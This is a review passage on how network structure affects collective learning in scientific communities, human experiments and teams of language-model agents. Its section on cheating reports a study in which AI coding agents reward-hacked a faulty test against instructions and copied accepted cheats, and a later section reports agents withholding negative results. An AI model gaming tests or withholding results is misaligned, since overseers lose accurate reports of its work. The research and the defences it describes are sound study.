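Doctors who treat Lyme disease have disagreed for decades about whether the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each discounts the other's evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, modelled this by letting trust fall as beliefs diverge. Their rule simplifies to the following, where d is the gap between two agents' credences and m sets how quickly trust falls:

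new credence = (1 − dm) × credence after a fully trusted result + dm × old credence

Once dm reaches 1, the agent ignores the other's results. Suppose the new treatment cures either 60% or 40% of patients, and m is 2. One doctor has a credence of 0.6 that it is the better treatment, and another has a credence of 0.2. The first doctor cures seven patients out of ten, and her credence rises to 0.88. With full trust, the second doctor's credence would rise to 0.56 and she would start using the treatment. Instead, she gives the result a fifth of its normal weight, and her credence rises only to 0.27. The gap is now 0.61, which puts dm above 1, so the second doctor ignores everything the first reports from then on, unless the first becomes less confident.

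Across all the settings tested, 40% of communities agreed on the better treatment, 10% agreed on the worse one and 50% stayed split. The exact shares depend on which settings were chosen. At m = 1, communities always agreed eventually, but took two to three times as long as with full trust.

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated only complete networks, so they did not compare sparse networks with dense ones. Their agents split even though they received every result, so adding links can't prevent a split. Removing links probably wouldn't help either, because a sceptic who hears from only two colleagues is less likely to find one whose views are close enough to hers for her to trust.

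Agents with confirmation bias distrust results that surprise them, whoever reports them. In one variant of Zollman's 2010 model, an agent accepts a colleague's result with a probability that depends on how likely she thought it was. For example, she might have about a 22% chance of accepting a result she thought had a 5% chance of occurring. If every result has some chance of acceptance, communities with this bias are slower but more often right, whether they form a ring, a wheel or a complete network. The bias keeps a run of misleading results from changing everyone's mind at once, much as a sparse network does. But if agents reject every result they consider less likely than a fixed threshold, they can split permanently, and fewer of them end up with true beliefs.

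### Biased and selective sources

Holman and Bruner, in *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, added an agent whose results are always biased towards the worse theory and who never changes its mind. One such agent is enough to stop an honest community from ever settling on the truth. Links between the honest scientists help against this agent, contrary to Zollman's advice to limit links.

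Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one 51%, but a biased laboratory reports 47% for the new one. On a ring, a doctor next to the laboratory sees its results, her own and those of one honest colleague. If the batches are equal in size, the three average 49.7%, and the new treatment looks worse than the old. On a complete network with nine honest doctors who all use the new treatment, the average is 50.6%, so it looks better. This protection is limited when few honest doctors are testing the new treatment. If only two are, everyone on a complete network sees the misleading 49.7%, and they may all abandon the new treatment. This calculation is not Holman and Bruner's.

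Agents can also learn whom to trust. In Holman and Bruner's model, scientists can give less weight to a source whose results look improbable given what they already believe. This greatly reduces the harm from a biased agent, but O'Connor and Weatherall point out that a scientist whom the agent has already influenced will find its results plausible and keep listening.

A source can mislead people while sharing only genuine results. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the tobacco industry's strategy of promoting genuine studies that happened to favour its position. In the model, a propagandist reads every scientist's results and shows policy makers only those that favour the worse treatment. The policy makers also follow some of the scientists directly. Even so, they can become almost certain that the worse treatment is better while the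 scientists agree on the truth.

In one setting, 20 scientists each treat ten patients per round, and the better treatment cures 55%. By chance, about 26% of the batches contain fewer than five cures, which gives the propagandist around five misleading batches to forward each round. By a rough count, a policy maker must follow about 16 of the 20 scientists before their full results outweigh the batches the propagandist selects. With batches of 1,000 patients, fewer than one in a thousand would mislead, so the propagandist would have almost nothing to send. Hiring more scientists can make matters worse, because it produces more misleading batches while each policy maker still follows the same few people.

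The best network among the scientists then depends on whether they or the propagandist are winning over the policy makers. When the better treatment cured 70% of patients and each batch held 20 patients, the scientists were winning. Policy makers learned more if the scientists formed a ring, because a ring took longer to reach agreement and so gave policy makers more time to learn from them. With a 55% cure rate and batches of five, the propagandist was winning, and a complete network did less damage because it ended the debate sooner. That advantage exists only because the simulation stops once the scientists agree, whereas a real propagandist could carry on.

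Weatherall and colleagues found that well-meaning journalists who always report one result from each side also slow the public's acceptance of the better treatment. The AI system that OpenAI used to pass insights between groups of agents also selects what to pass on, and any bias in its selection could affect every group at once. A funder can do harm without selecting results. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, simulated an "obfuscating" strategy that steers scientists towards experiments they can expect to learn little from, and concluded that this strategy is a plausible threat.

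### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

AI agents can also copy one another's false results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Agents received programming problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test.

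Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| The same kind of cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
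| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences show that it matters a great deal whether cheats are accepted, but that rejecting them only partly solves the problem, because other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while agents without one cheated 2% of the time. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends strongly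 on the task.

Cheating spread even though all these networks were sparse, with a density of about 0.02. Every agent had six neighbours, so the experiment can't show whether a denser network would have been worse. Cheating reached 34% in random networks and 26% in clustered ones, but the experiment was too small to establish that difference.

Extra honest colleagues help against a biased laboratory because their results outweigh the laboratory's. They offer less protection against cheating on a faulty test, because honest code fails the test. An agent that reads six honest attempts sees six failures, and in one experiment this alone raised cheating from 0% to 14%. The agents are also copying a method, so one example of cheating that works can be enough for it to spread.

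Agents can also pass on warnings. When the honest agents in the large networks told their neighbours that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. Among warned agents, 82% cheated when the cheat was labelled as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before any cheat is accepted. Nobody has tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

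Vaid usually planted the first cheat, so these experiments provide little evidence about how often cheating starts in working systems. Results also differ between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Being shown a message and being influenced by it

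A network diagram records which messages reach an agent, but the agent may act on only a few of them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, model this difference with a number β, the width of an agent's attention. Each source has a score that combines how much the agent has heard from it and how prominent it is in the network. Its share of influence is:

share = score^(1/β) / sum of score^(1/β) over all sources

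For three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the shares are as follows.

| Attention width β | Top source | Second source | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (narrow) | 99.4% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 10 (wide) | 35% | 33% | 32% |

Liu and colleagues measure how many independent opinions a group's final estimate is worth. If attention is narrow enough and nearly everyone ranks the same source first, the number is at most eight, even in a group of a million. With very wide attention and links that run both ways, the number is the square of the sum of all agents' link counts, divided by the sum of their squares. This gives 1,000 for a ring or a complete network of 1,000 agents, but less than four for a star, in which everyone is linked only to one central agent. So in this model, a sparse network has no advantage over a dense one. The estimate is worth more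 independent opinions when agents attend to many sources and no source has far more links than the rest.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on 24 copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, each of which held a different clue to a puzzle. They put a confidently wrong agent in the most prominent position. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points, and by 61 points in a 16-agent game of finding a hidden enemy. The collapse under narrow attention disappeared when they removed the wrong agent. It also shrank under a rule that reduces the influence of any source already getting more than its share of attention.

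In these experiments, the software controlled how many peers each agent heard from by choosing which messages it saw. The results show that hearing from more peers protects a group against one prominent mistake, but not how selectively a model reads when it is given a hundred messages. The agents also had fixed clues and ran no experiments.

For automated researchers, the distinction means that a list of who can read what may be a poor guide to who influences whom. In a forum open to every agent, each agent can read all the others, so the network of access is complete. But if the agents mostly follow the top of the leaderboard, as they often did in the Agora run, the network of influence is closer to a star whose centre changes each time an agent sets a new record.

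## Searching among many possible solutions: models and experiments

Zollman's doctors choose between two treatments, but researchers usually have far more options. Modellers represent these options as a landscape in which each possible solution is a point, the point's height is how well the solution works, and similar solutions lie close together. The group has to find the highest point.

In the standard landscape models, one test reveals exactly how good a solution is, so nobody gives up a good one because of an unlucky trial. A group can still settle on a poor solution because it tests only a small part of the landscape.

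### A landscape of eight treatments

Many of these models use the NK landscape, which comes from theoretical biology. A solution has N components, each with two settings. Each component's contribution depends on its own setting and those of K other components. The modeller draws the contributions at random, and the solution's score is their average.

Suppose a treatment has three components (N = 3): the dose (low or high), the form (tablets or injections) and the course (short or long). If the effect of the dose also depends on the form, the effect of the form on the course, and the effect of the course on the dose, K is 1. In the following invented example, a high dose contributes 0.9 with injections but 0.4 with tablets.

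| Dose | Form | Course | Contributions of dose, form and course | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Tablets | Short | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.60 |
| High | Tablets | Short | 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.43 |
| Low | Injections | Short | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.33 |
| Low | Tablets | Long | 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.47 |
| High | Injections | Short | 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.47 |
| High | Tablets | Long | 0.4, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.47 |
| Low | Injections | Long | 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.50 |
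| High | Injections | Long | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.80 |

If the scores are cure rates, the best treatment is a long course of high-dose injections, which cures 80% of patients. A doctor who gives a short course of low-dose tablets cures 60%. Her treatment is a local peak, because changing any one of its three features lowers the cure rate (to 43%, 33% or 47%). If she changes one feature at a time and keeps only improvements, she will never find the best treatment. A colleague who gives a long course of low-dose injections cures only 50%, but he can reach 80% by raising the dose.

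When K is 0, each component has one best setting regardless of the others, so a series of small improvements always leads to the best solution. Larger values of K produce more local peaks. With 20 components there are more than a million solutions, far too many for a group to test.

### Copying the best neighbour

*The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) presents the best-known simulation of agents who search a landscape like this by copying one another. Each agent looks at her neighbours' solutions and copies the best one if it beats her own. If none does, she changes one component of her solution at random and keeps the change if it helps.

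Suppose one of ten doctors cures 60% of patients with the tablets, another cures 50% with the low-dose injections, and the rest do worse. On a complete network, everyone sees the 60% treatment and copies it in the first round. No single change to that treatment improves it, so they all keep using it.

If the doctors are now arranged in a ring, with the first two on opposite sides, the 60% treatment travels one link per round and doesn't reach the doctor who gives injections until the fifth round. By then he has tried four changes of his own. One of the three possible changes leads to the 80% treatment, so the chance that he has found it is 1 − (2/3)^4, or about 80% (ignoring what the others may discover). If he has, his neighbours copy it, and it spreads around the ring.

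Lazer and Friedman found the same trade-off on complex problems. Networks that spread solutions quickly did better in the short run but worse in the long run, and frequent copying had the same effect.

This resembles the Zollman effect, but it doesn't depend on bad luck. The low-dose injections really are worse than the tablets, and the doctor who abandons them has read the evidence correctly. But he loses a starting point that was close to a much better treatment, as doctors would if they dropped Wu and O'Connor's drug that works only in combination with another therapy. Larger samples and a reliable verifier don't prevent this. Chen and colleagues' teams, whose agents build on a shared leaderboard, could therefore have this problem even if every score were exact.

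### Copying a better solution instead of the best

A group can also keep all its links and change how its members copy. In a variant of Lazer and Friedman's model with 100 agents and 20 components, an agent copies a random neighbour whose solution is better than hers, instead of always copying the best one. A doctor who cures 43% of her patients and can see treatments that cure 50% and 60% would copy each of them half the time. Some doctors would then still be using the low-dose injections when one of them thought of raising the dose.

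Groups that copied this way scored lower at first but usually finished higher than groups that always copied the best. A denser network lowered their scores only a little, but it greatly lowered the scores of groups that copied the best. Each agent gives up some immediate improvement but never moves to a solution worse than her current one.

The advantage was less reliable when agents copied in every round. An agent who has just copied a promising solution needs time to try changes to it. If she copies another right away, she may abandon the first before finding improvements to it, and the group gains nothing from the variety of solutions.

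Free-riding is a problem here too. In mixed groups, agents who always copied the best scored higher early on and ended up with the same solution as everyone else.

### Experiments with people

People don't have to follow either rule, and experiments with human subjects have given conflicting results. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had networked groups guess numbers for a score, and each person could see her neighbours' guesses and scores. Networks made of local cliques did better on problems that needed broad exploration, while those with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less.

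In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) then found that fast networks had an advantage even on a hard problem. In 256 web experiments, groups of 16 people searched a hidden two-dimensional landscape for its highest point. In each of 15 rounds, everyone chose a location and earned points according to its height. They could see where three other players had searched and what they had earned. Groups that shared information did better on average than people who searched alone, because good solutions spread.

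The average path length, which is the average number of links on the shortest route between two players, ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 across the eight networks. Players earned more on the networks with shorter paths, although the landscape had the features that were supposed to favour networks that spread information slowly. Zollman lists this experiment among those in which limiting information helped, but Mason and Watts reported the opposite.

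The evidence for a difference between networks is weaker than one would expect from the number of experiments. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) re-analysed 232 of the games. Each extra step of average path length was associated with 4.65 fewer points per player per round, or about eight points between the fastest and the slowest network. This result was statistically significant when the analysis treated every game as a separate observation (p = 0.010), but not when it compared only the eight network averages (p = 0.082).

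The experiment also did not test density. Every player had exactly three neighbours, so each network had 24 of the 120 possible links. Mason and Watts compared different arrangements of the same number of links, whereas a ring and a complete network differ in both number and arrangement. Their result is evidence for preferring links that reach across the group to links within a clique, but it doesn't show that everyone should see everyone else's results.

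Mason (2011) reports that players in this game did better for themselves by using a solution somebody had already found than by looking for new ones, which is the same free-rider problem as in bandit problems.

Slow networks won in a contest closer to real research. Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran a data science competition in which teams looked for better statistical models. They randomly assigned participants to a team with short paths between members or a slower one with long paths, and gave both teams the same problem. Their paper, *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, reports that the team with longer paths won every trial, on both the best solution anyone found and the average quality of its members' solutions.

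### Groups that separate and meet again

Some discoveries require someone to combine two different ideas. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested this with a task in which people mixed ingredients to make a remedy for a virtual virus. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students worked in groups of six. To find the most effective remedies, participants had to make two separate intermediate discoveries.

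In some groups, all six members could constantly see one another's solutions. In others, they worked in three pairs that exchanged members twice during the experiment, according to the review *Collective minds*. ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that nobody in the fully connected groups found the most complex remedies, compared with 58% in the partly connected ones.

Derex attributes this to people copying whoever is doing well. In a fully connected group, everyone soon follows the first success and stops working towards the other intermediate discovery. Separate pairs can reach different discoveries, and when someone changes pairs, the new partners can combine them. Some software agents work in similar "islands" that occasionally exchange solutions.

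The difference between the groups is large, but there were only 24 groups, and the task guaranteed that combining two lines of work would improve the result. Real researchers rarely know whether their problem has this form. Isolation alone would also have failed, because a pair that never met anyone else would have had to make both discoveries itself. The review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes later modelling work which found that, for this reason, an intermediate amount of connection can be best.

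Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) varied when people communicated rather than whom they communicated with. They gave groups of three the travelling salesperson problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Members saw one another's routes all the time in some groups, never in others, and only in certain rounds in the rest. According to the abstract on Lazer's page, *Collective cognition*, constant contact improved the average solution because people could use existing answers, but it made the best solution worse because they explored less.

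People in intermittent contact found the best route about as often as people who worked alone, and their routes were on average about as good as those of people in constant contact. During the breaks they developed their own routes, so they had different ones to compare at the next exchange. A developer could imitate this by letting agents exchange results at set times, without having to decide which agents are permanently linked.

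The best network for gathering information may be a poor one for interpreting it. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, gave 16-person networks a problem in which members had to collect information and propose theories. People in tightly clustered networks collected more varied information but proposed less varied theories. Someone who sees that a neighbour has already looked up a fact has a reason to look up a different one, but may also be tempted to adopt the neighbour's theory.

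### How people copy decides which network is best

*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) offers an explanation for the conflict between Lazer and Friedman's simulations and Mason and Watts's experiment. Barkoczi and Galesic simulated 100 agents on ten networks, including a complete network and scaled-up versions of all eight of Mason and Watts's designs. Each solution had 15 binary components, so there were 32,768 possible solutions. In every round, each agent looked at the solutions of randomly chosen contacts, usually three.

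Agents who followed the best member considered the highest-scoring solution they had seen, while conformists considered the most common one. For example, if two of a doctor's three contacts use a treatment that cures 50% of patients and the third uses one that cures 60%, a conformist considers the 50% treatment and an agent who follows the best member considers the 60% treatment. Under both rules, the agent adopted the solution only if it beat her own, and otherwise tried changing one component.

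On complex landscapes, groups that followed the best member did better on networks with longer paths, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, while conformists did better on networks with shorter paths, as in Mason and Watts's experiment. Barkoczi and Galesic measured path length by a network's diameter, the longest of the shortest routes between two agents. Across the ten networks, the correlation between diameter and performance was 0.83 for best-member groups and −0.77 for conformists.

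Conformists are slow to take up a new discovery because hardly anybody uses it at first. This delay gives the group time to explore, but on a slow network it can also leave different parts of the group using inferior solutions for too long, much like Zollman's stubborn doctors on a ring. Best-member agents, by contrast, get a good solution quickly on any network, and short paths leave them almost no time to find a better one.

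Barkoczi and Galesic's conformists did better than the best-member agents on every network. They use popularity only to choose which solution to consider, and they reject it if it scores lower than their own. This makes the result compatible with Weatherall and O'Connor's finding that the wish to conform can trap a community with a bad treatment. The doctors in Weatherall and O'Connor's model would use a treatment they believed was worse in order to match their neighbours.

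On a complete network, agents who looked at three others in each round also ended up with better solutions to complex problems than agents who looked at nine. So an operator might leave every result accessible but have each agent read only a small random sample. On simple landscapes with a single peak, every group found the best solution, and groups that followed their best member found it first.

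Mason and Watts's participants may have behaved like conformists. Barkoczi and Galesic could not observe their strategies directly, but point out that players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution when two or three of their neighbours had chosen it. Mason and Watts also found more exploration on the fast networks, which the simple account of premature convergence would not predict. According to a summary by He and colleagues, Mason and Watts themselves gave a different explanation, that people copied only partly and with errors, which kept enough variety in the group. Both habits slow down copying, so the data may not be enough to tell them apart.

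*Impact of network structure on collective learning* fits this account better than it fits the idea that fast networks are generally best. Much like Lazer and Friedman's agents, its participants made small changes to their statistical models and copied whole solutions that scored higher, and the slower networks performed better.

*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) adds agents with different skills, who can copy each other or work together to reach solutions that neither would have found alone. Agents found better solutions on a line when they mainly copied, and on a complete network when they mainly collaborated. For a complete network, the paper recommends collaborating first and copying later, because copying does the least harm once the group has explored. The benefit of collaboration depends on agents having different skills, which copies of a single language model may not have.

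### The same game with language models

He and colleagues gave the Mason–Watts game to groups of 16 language-model agents. Each agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The agents searched a grid of 101 by 101 cells for 15 rounds, with payoffs of up to 100 per round. In every round, each agent received the complete history of choices and payoffs for itself and its three neighbours. The groups played on the eight original networks and on 60 landscapes at three levels of difficulty.

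The agents chose the centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves. The centre is a reasonable first guess for someone searching alone, but 16 agents who all choose it learn the height of only one cell. In the hardest landscapes, about 5% of cells scored 80 or more. If the agents had started at random, the chance of at least one landing on such a cell would have been 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%.

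He and his colleagues then added one sentence to the first-round instructions, telling each agent to choose its starting point at random. This raised the average payoff by 9.44 points per round. The fastest and slowest networks differed by less than three points for every group of software agents, so choosing different starting points helped more than three times as much as choosing the best of the eight networks.

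The prompt had told the agents they belonged to a network. He and colleagues suggest that the agents did not consider where the others would start, but say that a simple preference for the middle of a grid could produce the same result. Either way, copies of one model with the same instructions made the same choice, and the network could not spread anything useful until they had moved apart.

For comparison, He and colleagues ran groups of programs that used Bayesian optimisation. Each program fits a smooth surface to the payoffs it has seen, estimates the payoff of every other cell and how uncertain that estimate is, and uses both to choose the next cell. One version chose the cell with the highest upper confidence bound on its payoff, and the other chose the cell with the largest expected improvement over the best payoff so far.

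| Group | Average payoff in the last round | Games in which somebody found a payoff of at least 99 | Copying rate | Change in payoff per extra step of path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, usual start | 84–91 | 25–54% | 77% | −0.41 (not significant) |
| Language model, random start | 93–97 | 62–76% | 86% | −1.37 |
| Upper confidence bound | 97–100 | 91–99% | 74% | −0.99 |
| Expected improvement | 97–100 | 91–99% | 75% | −1.26 |
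| People in the original experiment | Not comparable | Not comparable | 54% | −4.65 |

The ranges cover the three levels of difficulty. The people played on different landscapes, so neither their payoffs nor the size of their network effect can be compared with those of the programs. But the effect was in the same direction for the programs, since shorter paths helped both kinds of Bayesian optimisation, and helped the language models once they had random starting points.

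Faster networks only sped up the search. In the last round, the network made no detectable difference to the payoff of any group of software agents. By then, the agents were on average only two or three cells apart, compared with about ten for people, so their neighbours had little new to report. Harder landscapes did not shift the advantage towards slower networks, although Lazer and Friedman's model predicts that they would. However, the score may understate the disadvantage of a fast network, because it adds up the payoffs from all 15 rounds and so rewards finding a good answer early. A research group that only needs its final answer to be right would care more about the last round.

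The language models also seem to have copied less selectively. People who copied more tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.69). The correlation was 0.87 to 0.90 for the Bayesian programs, but only 0.42 for language models with random starts and 0.25 for those with the usual start. He and colleagues conclude that the language models often copied a neighbour's position without giving enough weight to how much it had earned.

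Their measure of copying is crude because it counts any choice within three cells of a neighbour's previous choice. An agent that stays on a peak counts as copying if its neighbour is already there. When all 16 agents start at the centre, even small independent steps count. The rates of 77% and 86% therefore include many nearby choices that involved no copying, and the gap between software and people may partly reflect how quickly each group gathered in one place.

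The comparison with Bayesian optimisation shows more about what limits these agents. Both kinds of program received results from three neighbours, but the Bayesian programs had found a near-perfect payoff more often by round 5 than the language models had by round 15. The language models made poor use of the results they already had, so more links would not have been the obvious remedy. For a numerical search like this one, a developer could let the agents call an optimisation program. Its advantage may not carry over to problems such as writing code or designing an experiment, which have no smooth surface to fit.

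He and colleagues tested only one model, with one prompt template and a medium reasoning setting. A stronger model, or one with different instructions, might spread out without being told to. All the agents also moved at the same time. Each always had three neighbours, so the experiment did not test a group in which every agent sees all the results.

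## Which kinds of research task gain from shared results

In the last section's searches, a low score for one solution did not rule out the solutions near it. In other research, a failed test rules something out for good. If a program still crashes with the network unplugged, the network isn't causing the crash, and nobody on the team needs to check it again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, studied how much such a result helps other searchers. In physics, an absorbing state is one that a system can't leave. Here it is a solved search, with no wrong hypotheses left. The paper distinguishes four kinds of search task by how the hypotheses are related.

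### Needle, chain, hierarchical and factorizable tasks

In a needle search, the candidates are unrelated, so an agent learns from a colleague's failure only that it need not repeat that test. Zheng and colleagues give the example of guessing a password, and testing unrelated compounds against a bacterium comes close. Ten agents that each test 100 compounds picked at random from a list of 1,000 will together cover about 65% of the list. If they divide the list beforehand, they can cover all of it without sharing any results.

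In a chain search, each experiment needs the result of the one before. For example, chemists may make a molecule in ten steps, each starting from the product of the last. A colleague's failure at one step doesn't rule out any options at later steps. If each step takes one round, the work takes ten rounds whether there is one agent or a thousand, and messages between agents can't shorten it.

However, many real steps are themselves searches of uncertain length, and sharing successes helps with these. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) analyses a chain in which a verifier confirms each completed step. Suppose one agent would need 2 days for the first step and 9 for the second, while another would need 8 and 3. Working separately, both finish after 11 days. If whoever completes a step first passes it on, they finish after 2 + 3 = 5 days.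 The gain disappears if the verifier can check only the finished product.

Splitting a chain of steps among agents can also make results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents on equal computing budgets. On planning tasks with a strict order, teams did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent, because coordination used up much of the budget. On financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, one kind of team did 80.8% better.

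In a hierarchical search, each question depends on the previous answer. Geneticists might trace a disease to a chromosome, then to a region of it, then to a gene. Ruling out a gene on chromosome 7 helps colleagues working on the same region but not those working on chromosome 12.

In a factorizable search, the same components recur in many hypotheses. Suppose four forces from a list of 16 act on a moving object, so there are 1,820 possible combinations. If one agent shows that friction is not among the four, it eliminates the 455 combinations that include friction. Every other agent can use that result, whichever combinations it is considering.

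### How many contacts a group needs

In Zheng and colleagues' model, each agent holds several hypotheses and builds them up one component at a time. In every round it tests m of them, receives the results of d other agents and drops any hypotheses the evidence refutes. It then extends each surviving hypothesis in b ways.

Let q be the chance that one reported test eliminates a particular wrong hypothesis. The hypothesis survives one contact's reports with probability 1 − mq, and those of d independent contacts with probability (1 − mq)^d. Each survivor produces b new hypotheses, so the number of wrong ones changes in each round by this factor:

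growth factor = b(1 − mq)^d

The formula leaves out the agent's own tests, which matter little if the agent holds many hypotheses. The critical communication degree is the number of contacts, d, at which the growth factors for all the rounds multiply to 1. With more contacts than that, the number of wrong hypotheses shrinks.

In a factorizable search with |L| possible components, a hypothesis that has t components contains any given one with probability t/|L|. This is the value of q, so longer hypotheses are easier to refute. A search for an answer with T components has T − 1 rounds of extension. When mq is small, ln(1 − mq) is close to −mq, so the growth and the losses balance when:

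(T − 1) ln b = dm × (1 + 2 + … + (T − 1)) / |L| = dm × T(T − 1) / (2|L|)

d = 2|L| ln b / (mT)

With 16 possible components, four in the answer, two extensions per hypothesis and one test per round, d is 2 × 16 × 0.693 / 4, or about 5.5.

Zheng and colleagues' table gives 6.10 for this case. Their appendix suggests the reason, which is that messages arrive one round late. In the first round there is nothing to read, so wrong hypotheses double unchecked and the other two rounds have to make up for it. Leaving out the first round's messages, and using exact logarithms instead of the approximation, gives:

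d = 3 ln 2 / −[ln(14/16) + ln(13/16)] = 6.10

The same method reproduces their prediction of 10.90 for a larger task with 46 components, six of which are in the answer. The growth factors for the smaller task are as follows.

| Contacts per agent | First round | Second round | Third round | All three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.17 | 0.87 | 2.04 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.03 |
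| 8 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

A group can pass the threshold without solving the problem. At six contacts, it ends with about as many wrong hypotheses as it started with. An agent that picks at random among the right hypothesis and nine wrong ones has only a 10% chance of success.

The formula does not include the number of agents, so six contacts each would still be about enough if 10,000 agents worked on this task. That takes 30,000 links, compared with about 50 million in a complete network. Even where sharing is most useful, then, a fairly sparse network can provide most of what the group needs.

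Hierarchical searches need more contacts as they get deeper. With ten options at each level, the chance that a colleague's test concerns the same path is one in ten at the first level, one in a hundred at the second and one in a thousand at the third. Zheng and colleagues' formula then gives a threshold of about 62 contacts for four levels and 145 for eight. In a factorizable search, doubling the depth roughly halves the threshold. Needle and chain searches have no such threshold, because their wrong hypotheses don't multiply.

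### Programs that already share refutations

Logic solvers have shared refutations for years. A solver searches for values of many yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions. When it reaches a contradiction, it records a combination of values that cannot all be right, and other copies can use that record.

*HordeSat* (2015) describes a solver that runs many copies in parallel. Sharing these records helped a great deal on problems from practical applications. On random problems, it was essential when no solution existed but useless or slightly harmful when one did, probably because proving there is no solution means ruling out every possibility, while finding one takes only a single lucky copy. *A Review of Literature on Parallel Constraint Solving* (2018) reports tests on up to 2,048 processor cores. The average speed-up was sometimes more than proportional to the number of cores,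 although the median was less, so a few problems gained far more than the typical one.

Even when every refutation is correct, there can be too many to send. The solver in *Scalable SAT Solving in the Cloud* (2022) sends the shortest first, filters out duplicates and limits the total volume. Refuting a combination of two yes-or-no values eliminates a quarter of all possible solutions, while refuting a combination of twenty eliminates about one in a million. Research groups with limited time to read could likewise share their broadest negative results first.

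### Tests with 40 agents

Zheng and colleagues tested the theory on three factorizable tasks. In the first, agents looked for a hidden combination of settings in an artificial puzzle. In the second, they looked for the six input settings that together trigger a fault in aircraft collision-avoidance software. A single test can rule out many hypotheses here, because if the software handles an input correctly, no combination of settings within that input can be the cause. In the third, they looked for which four of 16 possible forces govern a moving object.

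Each group had 40 agents. Each agent began with eight hypotheses and had 0, 8, 16, 24 or 39 contacts. Zheng and colleagues estimated the threshold by interpolating between these contact numbers, so small differences in the estimates mean little. Simple programs that followed the model's rules came close to its predictions on all three tasks, although on the physics task they needed about 17% more contacts than predicted.

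The researchers then used four language models. In one condition, software automatically sent every result to the agent's contacts. In another, the agents chose what to report and to whom, and the prompt allowed them to withhold or misstate results. Each cell in the middle columns below gives the threshold with automatic reporting first, then with free reporting.

| Agents | Puzzle | Software fault | Physics | Negative results reported when free to choose |
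|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 6.1 | 10.9 | 6.1 | All |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.6, 12.8 | 12.8, 17.7 | 8.8, 13.9 | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.6, 16.0 | 12.9, 29.2 | 8.3, 17.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4, 7.9 | 10.5, 12.9 | 11.0, 13.0 | 73% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.9, 7.1 | 10.1, 13.7 | 8.2, 8.5 | 84% |

No model clearly did better than the prediction, since the two figures below 10.9 are within the margin of error. Zheng and colleagues had thought capable models might need fewer contacts than the theory requires, because they can choose their tests intelligently instead of at random. But the agents tended to add components that someone had already confirmed, and left the doubtful parts of their hypotheses untested. They also ran many of the same tests.

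This overlap got worse when Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort. The average number of different components the agents tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3 on the software task and from 14.2 to 8.8 on the physics task. The agents all worked out which tests looked most informative and ran those, much as He and colleagues' agents all started at the centre of the grid. The threshold stayed about the same or rose.

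However, agents that reasoned more were at least as likely to complete the search. The threshold measures how quickly a group eliminates wrong hypotheses, and a group can be slow at this even when its members find the answer individually. More reasoning therefore reduced what the agents gained from colleagues without making them worse researchers. A developer could try to recover some of that gain by assigning different components to different agents.

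### Negative results that nobody reports

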